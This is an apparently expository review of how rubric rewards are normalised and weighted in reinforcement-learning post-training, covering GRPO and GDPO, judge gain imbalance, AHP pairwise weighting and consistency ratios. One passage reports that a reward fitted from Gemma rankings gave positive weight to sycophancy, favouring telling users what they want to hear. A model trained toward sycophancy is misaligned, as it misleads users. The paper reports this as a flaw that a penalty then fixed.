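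An outside comparison is less favourable to GDPO. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained coding models of four sizes with seven rewards. Averaged over four benchmarks, GRPO and GDPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other at the three smaller sizes, and GDPO led by 48.9% to 47.3% at the largest. Hu and colleagues' method beat both at every size. It adds up the rewards as GRPO does and changes only the divisor, replacing the covariances between rewards with correlations, so it ranks the responses in a group the same way as GRPO. Its advantage over GRPO must therefore come from the size of the updates. Some of GDPO's advantage over GRPO may also come from update size, which GDPO changes too.

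If size is the problem, the simplest fix is to leave out the division by the standard deviation. Totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of ±0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1. When Liu and colleagues tried this on tool calling, the model never learned the format, scoring 0% on it. But *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that training improved faster without the division. Its rewards were finely graded, and dividing would have given a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 nearly the same advantages as one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1.

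### When the judge is surer about some criteria

Unequal influence also arises when a single judge scores every criterion on the same scale. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a judge model whether a response satisfied each rubric item, and scored it as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". They define a criterion's reward gain $\Delta_k$ as the average score of responses that truly satisfy it minus the average score of those that don't. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the judge, the gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion one standard deviation above the average therefore counts about two and a half times as much as one that is one standard deviation below.

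Let $Y_{ik}$ be 1 if response $i$ really satisfies criterion $k$ and 0 if not. Each score is then a baseline $a_k$, plus $\Delta_k Y_{ik}$, plus a residual $\varepsilon_{ik}$, which is how far the judge's score lies from its average for responses of that kind. If $S_i$ is the number of criteria that response $i$ satisfies, out of $K$, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain, the difference between two rewards splits exactly into three terms:

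$$R_i - R_j = \frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk}) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})$$

The first term favours the response that satisfies more criteria. The second depends on how large the gains are for the criteria that only one response satisfies, and the third is the judge's noise. For example, suppose three criteria have gains of 36, 9 and 9, and there is no noise. Response $i$ satisfies the last two and response $j$ only the first. The first term is +6 and the second is −12, so $j$ wins by 6 although it satisfies fewer criteria.

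Fan and colleagues tested this on PointRubric, a dataset with true labels for every criterion. Mistral's raw scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the second term helped the better response, but only 86.4% when it hurt that response.

The obvious cure is to subtract $a_k$ from each score and divide by $\Delta_k$, so that every criterion has a gain of 1. Fan and colleagues did this with the true labels, which a developer wouldn't have in training, and it made the rankings worse. The table gives the percentage of groups that each method put in exactly the right order. (RubricHub-6 is a harder set with 16 criteria and six responses per prompt, labelled by models.)

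| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Gains equalised | Scores clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30 | 70.26 | 77.22 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87 | 12.39 | 16.11 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89 | 79.14 | 85.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99 | 21.95 | 42.12 |

Equalising removes the second term but enlarges part of the third, because it also divides the residuals by the gains. Two errors of 3 points, which counted the same before the division, become 0.08 on the criterion with a gain of 36 and 0.33 on one with a gain of 9. A small gain may mean that the judge can hardly tell whether a response satisfies the criterion, in which case equalising gives more weight to the judge's least reliable judgments. The team also computed the gains separately for each group, from only a few responses, so some gains were probably small by chance. Estimating the gains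 from more data might reduce the harm.

A related experiment used PointRubric's official weights, which are 3 for hard requirements and 1 for soft ones. The correct ranking was defined by applying these weights to the true labels. Even so, applying them to the judges' scores did worse than equal weights in four of ten settings and no better in another two.

The remedy Fan and colleagues propose is dual-center clipping, which limits how much any one criterion can contribute:

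1. Pool all the scores in the group, for every response and every criterion, and sort them.
2. Split the list into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that minimises the total distance of the scores from their cluster's median.
3. Raise every score below the low median to that median, and lower every score above the high median to that one.
4. Average the clipped scores for each response.

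If the medians in the example above were 0 and 12, and unsatisfied criteria scored 0, the gain of 36 would shrink to 12 and the two gains of 9 would stay the same. Response $i$ would then win by 18 to 12 before averaging.

Clipping did better than the raw scores in all four settings, though the improvement for Qwen on PointRubric was only two groups out of 417. Nearly all of the improvement came from the upper limit. Across the four settings, clipping only from above got 1,004 of 1,964 groups right, and clipping from both sides got 1,007. Replacing Mistral with the better judge helped far more, adding 10 points on one dataset and 22 on the other.

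The effect in training was larger. The team trained Mistral with GRPO on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, using Qwen as the judge. On WritingBench, which scores writing from 10 to 100, training on raw judge scores raised the model's result from 43.3 to 45.8, and training on clipped scores raised it to 52.2, averaged over three runs. The team didn't train a version that normalised each criterion by its spread, so we can't tell from this experiment whether clipping is better than *MO-GRPO* or *GDPO*.

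### Normalising is also a choice of weights

Dividing a score by its standard deviation and adding it is the same as giving it a weight of $1/\sigma_i$. Normalising therefore replaces the developer's weights with new ones for every group, and the less the responses differ on a criterion, the larger its weight. In this group, they differ a lot in accuracy and hardly at all in politeness:

| Response | Accuracy | Politeness | Plain sum | Sum after normalising |
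|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.97 | 1.87 | 0.88 |
| b | 0.6 | 0.99 | 1.59 | 2.10 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.27 | −1.31 |
| d | 0.2 | 0.97 | 1.17 | −1.67 |

The standard deviations are 0.27 and 0.009, so each hundredth of a point of politeness is now worth about 0.32 points of accuracy. Response b now ranks above a because of a difference in politeness that no reader would notice. Fixed weights keep the rate of exchange between criteria constant but let each criterion's influence vary from group to group, and normalising does the reverse.

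For pass-or-fail rubric items, the effect of normalisation depends on how many responses fail. If half of a group of 16 fail an item, passing is worth 2 units more than failing after normalisation. If only one response fails, passing is worth 4.1 units more. This larger difference may be useful when the item checks for a dangerous error, but it is the same size when the item checks for a missing heading.

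The difference may also be pure noise. In Fan and colleagues' notation, the variance of a criterion's scores is $\Delta_k^2\,\theta_k(1-\theta_k)$ plus the variance of the residuals, where $\theta_k$ is the share of responses that satisfy the criterion. If every response satisfies it, the first term is zero and only the judge's noise remains. Normalising then scales that noise up to the same size as a real difference on another criterion. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a single reward, GRPO's division makes updates noisier on prompts where the rewards vary little.

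Some recipes guard against this. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) ignores a criterion in any group where the standard deviation of its scores is at most 5% of its score range. In the table, politeness would drop out and a would rank first. But the cutoff is abrupt, because a criterion just above it gets its full normalised weight. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each weight by $(1 - s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is how close the criterion's average score is to its maximum and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the discount. This also ranks a first when $\gamma = 1$. In the paper's mathematics experiments, it improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. But the discount would also shrink the weight of safety once most responses were safe, which few developers would want.

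Another option is to fix the scale in advance. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on an older translation dataset, and used those values for every group. This also prevented the one-sided training, though normalising within each group did slightly better. They conclude that having a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for each group. A fixed scale needs an extra pass over the data and, they note, may fit some types of text badly, but it also keeps the rate of exchange the same for every prompt. A developer can therefore check that rate against real pairs of responses, as with swing weights.

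## Where should the weights come from?

A fixed scale defines what a point on each criterion means, but not how many points of clarity should make up for a lost point of accuracy. Developers can set the weights directly, derive them from judgments about pairs of criteria, or fit them to data on which responses people or models prefer.

Most rubric recipes use direct assignment. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two conventions, in which either each type of criterion, such as hard or soft, has a fixed weight or the rubric itself gives a weight for every item. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics with a weight for every item. Critical items have a weight of 5, important ones 3 or 4, and optional ones 1 or 2. About a fifth of the 75,251 items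 have negative weights and penalise faults.

Assigning weights directly takes little effort, but it assumes that whoever chooses them can consider all the criteria at once and knows how much more important a 5 is than a 3. The studies of range sensitivity found that people do this poorly when the criteria have different ranges. Language models have other problems with it, such as giving different ratings from one attempt to the next.

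### The analytic hierarchy process

Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) in the early 1970s. In AHP, people compare criteria two at a time instead of assigning all the weights at once. *The Analytic Hierarchy Process* (R. W. Saaty, 1987) gives the scale for these comparisons. A 1 means that the two criteria are equally important, 3 that one is moderately more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely. Even numbers are for compromises between neighboring levels.

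Suppose a developer judges accuracy to be moderately more important than clarity (3) and strongly more important than brevity (5), and puts clarity slightly ahead of brevity (2). The answers go into a matrix whose rows and columns are accuracy, clarity and brevity, in that order:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 5 \\ 1/3 & 1 & 2 \\ 1/5 & 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entry $a_{ij}$ is the importance of criterion $i$ relative to criterion $j$. The matrix is reciprocal ($a_{ji} = 1/a_{ij}$), so the developer only has to fill in the upper triangle, which takes $n(n-1)/2$ judgments for $n$ criteria.

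If the judgments fitted together perfectly, every entry would be a ratio of two weights, $a_{ij} = w_i/w_j$. Here they don't quite fit. Accuracy is 3 times as important as clarity and clarity twice as important as brevity, so accuracy should be 6 times as important as brevity, but the developer said 5. (The disagreement is tiny by Saaty's measure, the consistency ratio.) AHP therefore needs a compromise, and the standard one is the principal eigenvector, the set of positive weights that satisfies

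$$A w = \lambda_{\max}\, w$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. For this matrix, the weights are about 0.65 for accuracy, 0.23 for clarity and 0.12 for brevity.

The equation makes sense if each entry $a_{ij}$ is read as an estimate of $w_i/w_j$. Then $a_{ij} w_j$ is an estimate of $w_i$, so the first row contains three estimates of the weight of accuracy. These are 0.648 (the weight itself), 3 × 0.230 = 0.690 and 5 × 0.122 = 0.610, and they average 0.649. The eigenvector is the set of weights for which every row's average estimate is the same multiple of the weight it estimates, here 1.001. A program can find it by starting with equal weights, multiplying them by the matrix, rescaling the result to add up to 1, and repeating. The first round gives 0.641, 0.238 and 0.121, and the second already gives 0.649, 0.230 and 0.122.

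The main alternative takes the geometric mean of each row. The products of the rows are 15, 2/3 and 1/10, and their cube roots are 2.47, 0.87 and 0.46. Dividing each by their total of 3.80 gives 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12 again. *Characterization of the row geometric mean ranking with a group consensus axiom* (2017) explains that this method finds the perfectly consistent matrix closest to the developer's, measuring distance by the squared differences between the logarithms of the entries.

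The eigenvector and the geometric mean always agree with three criteria, but they can differ with four or more. In *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, Bozóki and Csató (2026) give an example with five options in which the eigenvector gives the second option 39.0% of the weight and the first 36.6%. If people are instead asked how much *less* important each option is, and their answers are exactly the reciprocals, the first option leads by 40.6% to 36.4%. The geometric mean can't reverse the ranking this way, because inverting every answer inverts every row's mean, and in this example it puts the first option ahead in both cases. R. W. Saaty recommends the eigenvector for important decisions because approximations to it can change the ranking. That is a reason to use the eigenvector only if its ranking is the right one, and Bozóki and Csató find stronger axiomatic support for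 the geometric mean. In practice the differences are usually small, so a developer who prefers the geometric mean because it can be calculated in a spreadsheet loses little by using it.

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) traditionally asks which criterion is more important, but the answer doesn't determine how many points of clarity one point of accuracy is worth. The developer can keep AHP's arithmetic but ask how many times more valuable it is to go from the worst to the best accuracy score than from the worst to the best clarity score. The developer then divides each weight by the range of its score, as in swing weighting.

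AHP was also designed for short lists. R. W. Saaty advises comparing fewer than ten things at once, because with more, each weight is small and errors distort it. A 20-item rubric needs 190 pairwise judgments, which few people would make carefully for even one prompt.

### Language models as the ones who compare

A language model doesn't get bored by 190 questions. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, have one compare the items of a rubric in pairs, using a simplified form of AHP:

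1. For every pair of items, the model reads the user's prompt and the whole rubric and says which item is more important, or that neither is. It answers twice, with the items in both display orders, because language models tend to favour an option for its position.
2. If both answers name the same item, that item's entry in the matrix is a fixed ratio $\alpha$ and the other's is $1/\alpha$. In all other cases, both entries are 1.
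3. If the judgments contradict each other too much, the model reconsiders all of them once, which adds a little under a point of accuracy on average.
4. The principal eigenvector gives the weights, which then apply to every response to that prompt.

The instructions define an item's importance as its scoring weight, so missing a more important item must lower the score more. For yes-or-no items, this is close to a swing-weighting question.

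The model doesn't have to estimate *how much* more important one item is than another. If it ranks accuracy above clarity and both above brevity, the weights are 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20 with $\alpha = 2$, and 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14 with $\alpha = 3$. Yang and colleagues prove that when the judgments contain no contradictions, the weights follow the order of the judgments for any $\alpha$ above 1. But every entry lies between $1/\alpha$ and $\alpha$, so no item can weigh more than $\alpha^2$ times as much as another.

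One of their examples shows why the limit matters. Under equal weights, a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France loses to a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing. Suppose the model ranks correctness above the heading and the closing, and ranks those two equally. With $\alpha = 2$, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the two responses tie. With $\alpha = 3$, the correct response wins, but it would lose again if the rubric had four such trivial items.

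The team tested the weights on six benchmarks, each made up of prompts with two responses and a label for the better one. Every method used the same rubrics and the same marks from the judge, and only the weights differed. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the better response got the higher score, with half credit for ties:

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Direct numbers | Importance labels | Correlation-based | Pairwise |
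|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

For "direct numbers", a model assigned all the weights at once. The labels are those of Gunjal and colleagues, such as Essential and Important. The correlation-based method, RRD-WU, gives less weight to items that overlap.

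Pairwise weights were the most accurate on all six benchmarks. They beat equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points and direct numbers by 1.3 to 3.9. Counting rivals that the table leaves out, their lead over the best rival on each benchmark was only 0.2 to 1.3 points. The team chose the ratio and the threshold for reconsidering separately for each benchmark, which could easily account for a lead of 0.2. That tuning probably doesn't account for the lead over equal weights, because with GPT-4.1 choosing the weights, every ratio they tried from 2 upwards beat RRD-WU on average over four of the benchmarks.

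Averaged over the six, direct numbers gained only 0.2 points over equal weights, while labels gained 1.5 and pairwise judgments 2.6. Asking for a label instead of a number therefore gets more than half the benefit of pairwise judgments with a tiny fraction of the tokens. Pairwise weighting used between 40,000 and 186,000 input tokens per prompt with GPT-4.1. Its benefit seems to come from giving the model one small question at a time, not from comparing in pairs alone. MAPLE, another of the rivals, also compares criteria in pairs, using several models, but it scored below the labels on average. When Yang and colleagues put all the pairs into a single query, their method lost most of its advantage.

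The choice of judge affected accuracy far more than any of this. On JudgeBench, with equal weights, accuracy was 58.9% when GPT-4.1-mini checked the items and 80.2% when Gemini-3.5-Flash did.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small policies with GRPO, using the weighted scores as rewards. These are the resulting win rates on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2.0 (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard (corrected for style):

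| Policy and benchmark | Before training | Equal weights | Averaged direct numbers | Correlation-based | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval | 16.7 | 19.1 | 22.7 | 20.4 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Arena-Hard | 27.6 | 28.6 | 29.6 | 29.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | 53.4 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 56.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 42.1 | 43.7 | 45.1 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
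| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 72.3 | 74.2 | 73.3 | 74.4 | 75.2 |

("Averaged direct numbers" is RACE-SC, which has a model assign the weights several times and takes the mean.) Across these two benchmarks and a third, pairwise weights gave the best result on 14 of 15 measures. On AlpacaEval they produced two to three times the improvement that equal weights did, a large gain given that the rubrics and judge were the same. The leads over the best competing method are again small, mostly around a point, and have no error bars. GPT-4.1 also chose the weights and judged the final responses. If GPT-4.1 favors certain kinds of response, training on its weights would help a policy produce them. Averaged direct numbers had the same advantage, though, so the comparison with that method is fair.

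### Full AHP with a model as judge

Other teams have kept the 1 to 9 scale. In *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) had models judge 620 pairs of responses from JudgeBench. The models either scored each response directly or scored it on several criteria and weighted them with AHP. The team also tried a fuzzy version of AHP, which replaces each judgment with a low, a middle and a high value, so a judgment of 3 might become (2, 3, 4). The model also states its confidence, from 0 to 1, and the range shrinks accordingly, so a confidence of 0.5 would give (2.5, 3, 3.5). The method takes geometric means of the low, middle and high values separately, then averages the three results for each criterion. A final system, DualJudge, blends the AHP score with the direct one.

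With scores from 1 to 10, the weakest judge, gpt-oss-20b, was 69.8% accurate with direct scoring, 75.4% with fuzzy AHP and 77.6% with the blend. Qwen3.5-9B gained less than a point with fuzzy AHP and lost more than a point with ordinary AHP. The strongest judge, Qwen3.5-35B, did best with direct scoring, at 87.4%, though with scores from 1 to 5 it did half a point better with fuzzy AHP. He and colleagues conclude that structure helps weak judges most, perhaps because strong ones already make the trade-offs internally.

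This is weaker evidence for AHP than it looks. Unlike direct scoring, the AHP versions split quality into criteria and weight them. He and colleagues didn't test the same criteria with equal weights, so the whole gain could come from the splitting. Gunjal and colleagues found that small judges gain most from seeing a rubric, which makes this fairly plausible.

Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had models carry out the whole AHP procedure on 60 legal questions, from inventing criteria to choosing an answer. Instructions to follow AHP raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 73.3% to 78.3%, or about three more correct answers, but made Mistral and Llama 3 notably worse. Models of that size apparently have trouble following so many steps at once, which is another reason to ask small questions separately and leave the arithmetic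 to a program.

### Fitting weights to rankings

A developer who can say which of two responses is better, but not why, can let a program find the weights. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *From Constitutions to Control*. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items and used the 89 that varied enough in their experiments. Their reward $r$ is a weighted sum of the item scores.

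To get rankings, they showed a model the constitution and several responses to a prompt and asked it to pick the best, then the best of the rest, and so on. They fitted the weights with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula from pairs to rankings. At each step, the probability of picking one of the remaining responses is proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is its reward. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of picking the best one first is 67%, and the probability of then picking the second is 73%, so the full ranking has a probability of 49%. The fitted weights maximize the probability of the observed rankings, about 800 for each model.

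Fitting the weights solves the problem of units. If a scorer switches from fractions to percentages, its fitted weight drops to a hundredth of its previous value and the reward stays the same. Fitting assumes that the rankings reflect what the developer wants and that a weighted sum can represent them. If raters overlook wrong drug doses, the fit will give accuracy too little weight.

Gaebler and colleagues found that rankings can produce the wrong weights. When Gemma 3 12B did the ranking, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward favoured telling users what they want to hear, which the constitution explicitly discourages. The weight was near zero with Qwen3 14B and negative with GPT-OSS 20B. A developer can see and correct such a weight, which would be hidden in an ordinary reward model. When the team added a penalty for sycophancy and retrained, all three models' ratings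 of a text depended much less on whether the user had claimed to like it.

The sign of a single fitted weight isn't always meaningful. If two items nearly always get the same score, weights of 3 and −1 fit about as well as 1 and 1, and with 89 items some surely overlap. The team also fitted a version that barred negative weights for desirable behaviours and positive weights for undesirable ones, and the training results were similar. This constraint seems a sensible default, since a developer usually knows which direction is good even when the size of the weight is unclear. But it would still allow weights of 2 and 0 for the overlapping pair.

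The fitted reward also ranked responses plausibly. When Gemma or Qwen supplied the rankings, it agreed with neural reward models about as well as those models agreed with each other on prompts that set helpfulness against harm. With GPT-OSS, the rank correlations on these prompts were only 0.35 to 0.45. Agreement was lower on the other kinds of prompt.

Having few features can be an advantage. The team altered some of the rankings to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Neural reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the policies. The rubric reward mostly didn't, because its discrimination item measures whether a model treats people differently and can't specify which sex should benefit.

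Changing the weights by hand after fitting had predictable effects. More weight on conservative arguments and less on liberal ones moved the models' answers to the right, even on topics left out of training. More weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more harmful. However, the team trained the models to imitate the highest-scoring response from a fixed pool for each prompt, rather than using reinforcement learning, so the models couldn't find new responses that exploit the weights.

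### Weights from the scores alone

Some methods use neither importance judgments nor preferences, and look only at how the scores behave. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a language model rate the responses in 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules. For each rule they computed the entropy of its ratings, $H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z) \ln p_k(z)$, where $p_k(z)$ is the share of responses with rating $z$. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if the ratings are spread evenly over all levels. Rules with higher entropy picked the response that people preferred less often, with a correlation of −0.93 across the ten rules. ENCORE therefore sets

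$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

with $\tau = 2$ by default. If one rule's entropy is 1 higher than another's, its weight is 39% lower. On a scale with ten levels, entropy can't exceed 2.3, so the largest weight would be at most 3.2 times the smallest. This is a fairly gentle departure from equal weights.

ENCORE assumes that scattered ratings are unreliable. Li and colleagues support this with a theorem that fitting gives almost no weight to a rule with maximum entropy, but they assume that such a rule doesn't rate better responses higher. A perfect rule could also have maximum entropy if it used every level equally often. So the case for ENCORE rests on the correlation between entropy and unreliability, which comes from ten safety rules and may not hold for qualities such as clarity, where responses differ by degrees.

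On the safety part of RewardBench, the weights worked well:

| Weights | Llama-3.1-8B | FsfairX-Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Random (mean of three draws) | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| Gating network | 86.0% | not tested |
| ENCORE | 88.5% | 83.1% |

With the first model, nearly all of the gain over equal weights came from one of five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With the second, random weights beat equal weights by almost three points. Since random weights can gain that much, a three-point gain from a particular formula is only moderate evidence that the formula is right.

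RRD-WU instead uses the scores to find criteria that overlap. Suppose a rubric has three items and two of them always get the same mark. Equal weights then give two thirds of the total to a single quality, while weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 would give each quality half. The method assumes that correlated items repeat each other, which is false if they are separate merits that good responses happen to share. It also ignores importance, as Yang and colleagues point out. Even so, it was the best of the rivals to pairwise judgments on average in their tests, gaining about 1.7 points over equal weights, compared with 2.6 for pairwise judgments. Double counting may therefore be as big a problem for generated rubrics as misjudged importance. Some of the gain from pairwise judgments could also come from reducing double counting, because the model is told to rank a duplicate item below a specific,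 unique one.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Safety should presumably count for more in a question about explosives than in one about algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model whose weights depend on the prompt. ArmoRM scores each response on 19 objectives, such as correctness and verbosity. A small gating network takes the prompt as input and produces 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. The team trained this network on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and kept the rest of the model fixed.

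Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so any set of non-negative weights would have rewarded long answers. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, $r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$, and chose $\lambda_i$ so that each adjusted score was uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench. The ordinary reward model it started from scored 83.6, and a model about 40 times its size scored 89.3. But these comparisons don't separate the effect of the changing weights from the effects of the 19 objectives and the correction for length. The gating network in Li and colleagues' table is a closer test because it uses the same scores as the other methods there. It beat equal weights by only half a point, but all of those prompts were about safety, so there was little reason to vary the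 weights.

Another weakness of learning weights from preferences is that many sets of weights put the preferred response first. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this in emotional support conversations. It trains a model to write a weighted rubric for each conversation, and rewards the model when the rubric scores the preferred reply higher. A second reward checks the ranking of the weights, but not their exact values, against how often the preferred reply uses each kind of support. Yang and colleagues' fixed ratio rests on a similar view of what the data can support.

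### Are equal weights hard to beat?

An old argument holds that all this effort is unnecessary. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), collected evidence on predicting outcomes such as students' grades from several measures. Formulas with fitted weights predicted better than experts' intuition, but so did formulas with unoptimised weights, and equal weights were quite robust. Daniel Kahneman, quoted in *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013), concludes that equal weights are likely to predict new cases as accurately as a regression fitted to the original data, provided that each measure has some validity and the measures are first put on comparable scales.

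One reason is that fitted weights also fit the noise in the data. The other is that totals are not very sensitive to weights. For example, if the three scores follow bell curves with equal spread and are uncorrelated, the AHP weights of 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12 put two random responses in the same order as equal weights do 81% of the time. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, agreement rises to 89%. The weights matter more when criteria conflict. If accuracy and brevity have a correlation of −0.5 and clarity is uncorrelated with both, agreement falls to 74%.

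The recent results fit this finding better than the papers' enthusiastic descriptions suggest. Weights that a language model gave directly as numbers beat equal weights by 0.2 points on average and the gating network by 0.5. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, even the official weights often did no better than equal ones. The careful methods do better, but by about 1 to 5 points of accuracy, much less than a better judge can add.

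Rubrics written by language models also fail to meet the conditions under which equal weights do well. Dawes used a few measures that someone had chosen because they were informative. A generated rubric may include items for a heading, a friendly closing and three versions of the same recommendation. Equal weights then count the recommendation three times and give the heading as much weight as a substantive item. Deleting the duplicates and trivia first might bring equal weights close to the pairwise ones, but none of these experiments tried it.

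Dawes's formula also didn't change the people whose outcomes it predicted. Two sets of weights that agree on 89% of ordinary pairs can still favour very different responses at the extremes, which is where training pushes the policy. This may be why a 2.6-point gain in accuracy on pairs went with a two- to threefold difference in improvement on AlpacaEval. If so, accuracy on fixed pairs understates how much the weights matter in training, and a developer has to train a policy with each set and compare the results to find out whether new weights are worth the trouble.

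## What does a consistency check on pairwise judgments establish?

Training a policy on every candidate set of weights takes a lot of compute. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) includes a check that takes much less and uses only the pairwise judgments. With three criteria, AHP requires three judgments, but any two are enough to determine the weights, so the third can be checked against them. For a 20-item rubric, 19 well-chosen judgments would determine the weights, but AHP requires 190.

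### The consistency ratio

A matrix of judgments is consistent if $a_{ik} = a_{ij}\,a_{jk}$ for any three criteria. In other words, comparing two criteria directly gives the same answer as comparing them through a third. The entries are then exact ratios of weights, and the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ equals the number of criteria $n$. For any other matrix it is larger, and Saaty's consistency index measures the excess:

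$$\mathrm{CI} = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - n}{n - 1}$$

Yang and colleagues rewrite the index in a form that is easier to interpret. For each pair of criteria, let $\varepsilon$ be the judgment divided by the ratio of the resulting weights. The pair's misfit is $\varepsilon + 1/\varepsilon - 2$, which is zero when the judgment equals that ratio. CI is half the average misfit over all pairs.

Random judgments give a higher CI when there are more criteria, so Saaty divided the CI by the random index (RI), the average CI of many random matrices of the same size. The result is the consistency ratio, $\mathrm{CR} = \mathrm{CI}/\mathrm{RI}$. *Research on the Evaluation Index System of Enterprise Production Efficiency* (2024) lists Saaty's RI values, which include 0.58 for three criteria, 0.90 for four and 1.49 for ten. Later calculations differ slightly. For example, *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete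 pairwise comparison matrices* (2021) gives 0.884 for four. The usual limit for the CR is 0.10, a tenth of the average inconsistency of random judgments. If the CR is higher, the person who made the judgments should revise them.

In the earlier example, a developer judged accuracy to be 3 times as important as clarity and 5 times as important as brevity, and clarity twice as important as brevity. The CR of those judgments is 0.003. Now suppose the developer keeps the judgments about accuracy but says that brevity is twice as important as clarity. The judgments about accuracy imply that clarity is 5/3 times as important as brevity. The largest eigenvalue rises to 3.163, which gives a CI of 0.082 and a CR of 0.14, so the developer has to reconsider the judgments.

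The CR doesn't show which judgment is wrong. Changing any one of the three can make the matrix perfectly consistent, but the weights depend on which one changes:

| Change | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.147 | 0.196 |
| Clarity is 1.67 times as important as brevity | 0.652 | 0.217 | 0.130 |
| Accuracy is only 1.5 times as important as brevity | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
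| Accuracy is 10 times as important as clarity | 0.769 | 0.077 | 0.154 |

The last three rows all have a CR of zero, yet the weight of brevity ranges from 0.13 to 0.33.

With three criteria, a CR below 0.10 means the direct and indirect comparisons differ by a factor of less than about 2.8. According to *Size independence of consistency index for pairwise comparison matrices* (2026), Saaty first proposed 0.1 as a limit for CI, without a theoretical basis, and later applied the same number to CR.

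### When the model only names the more important criterion

The limit is even harder to justify when a language model is asked only which of two criteria matters more, not by how much. Yang and colleagues code each answer as a fixed ratio $\alpha$. Suppose the model ranks accuracy above clarity, clarity above brevity and accuracy above brevity. These answers give a single ranking with no contradiction. But if $\alpha$ is 3, the indirect comparison of accuracy with brevity gives 3 × 3 = 9, while the direct one gives 3. The CR is 0.12, so the matrix fails. If $\alpha$ is 2, the same answers have a CR of 0.05 and pass.

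The table gives the CR for a clean ranking and for answers that contain a circle, in which the model puts one criterion above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first:

| Answers | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Three criteria, clean ranking | 0.046 | 0.117 |
| Three criteria, circle | 0.431 | 1.149 |
| Ten criteria, clean ranking | 0.044 | 0.113 |
| Ten criteria, ranked except for one circle of three neighbours | 0.047 | 0.122 |

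With ten criteria, the choice of $\alpha$ affects the consistency ratio (CR) far more than a contradiction in the judgments does. A ranking without cycles fails the check when $\alpha$ is 3, while one with a cycle passes when $\alpha$ is 2.

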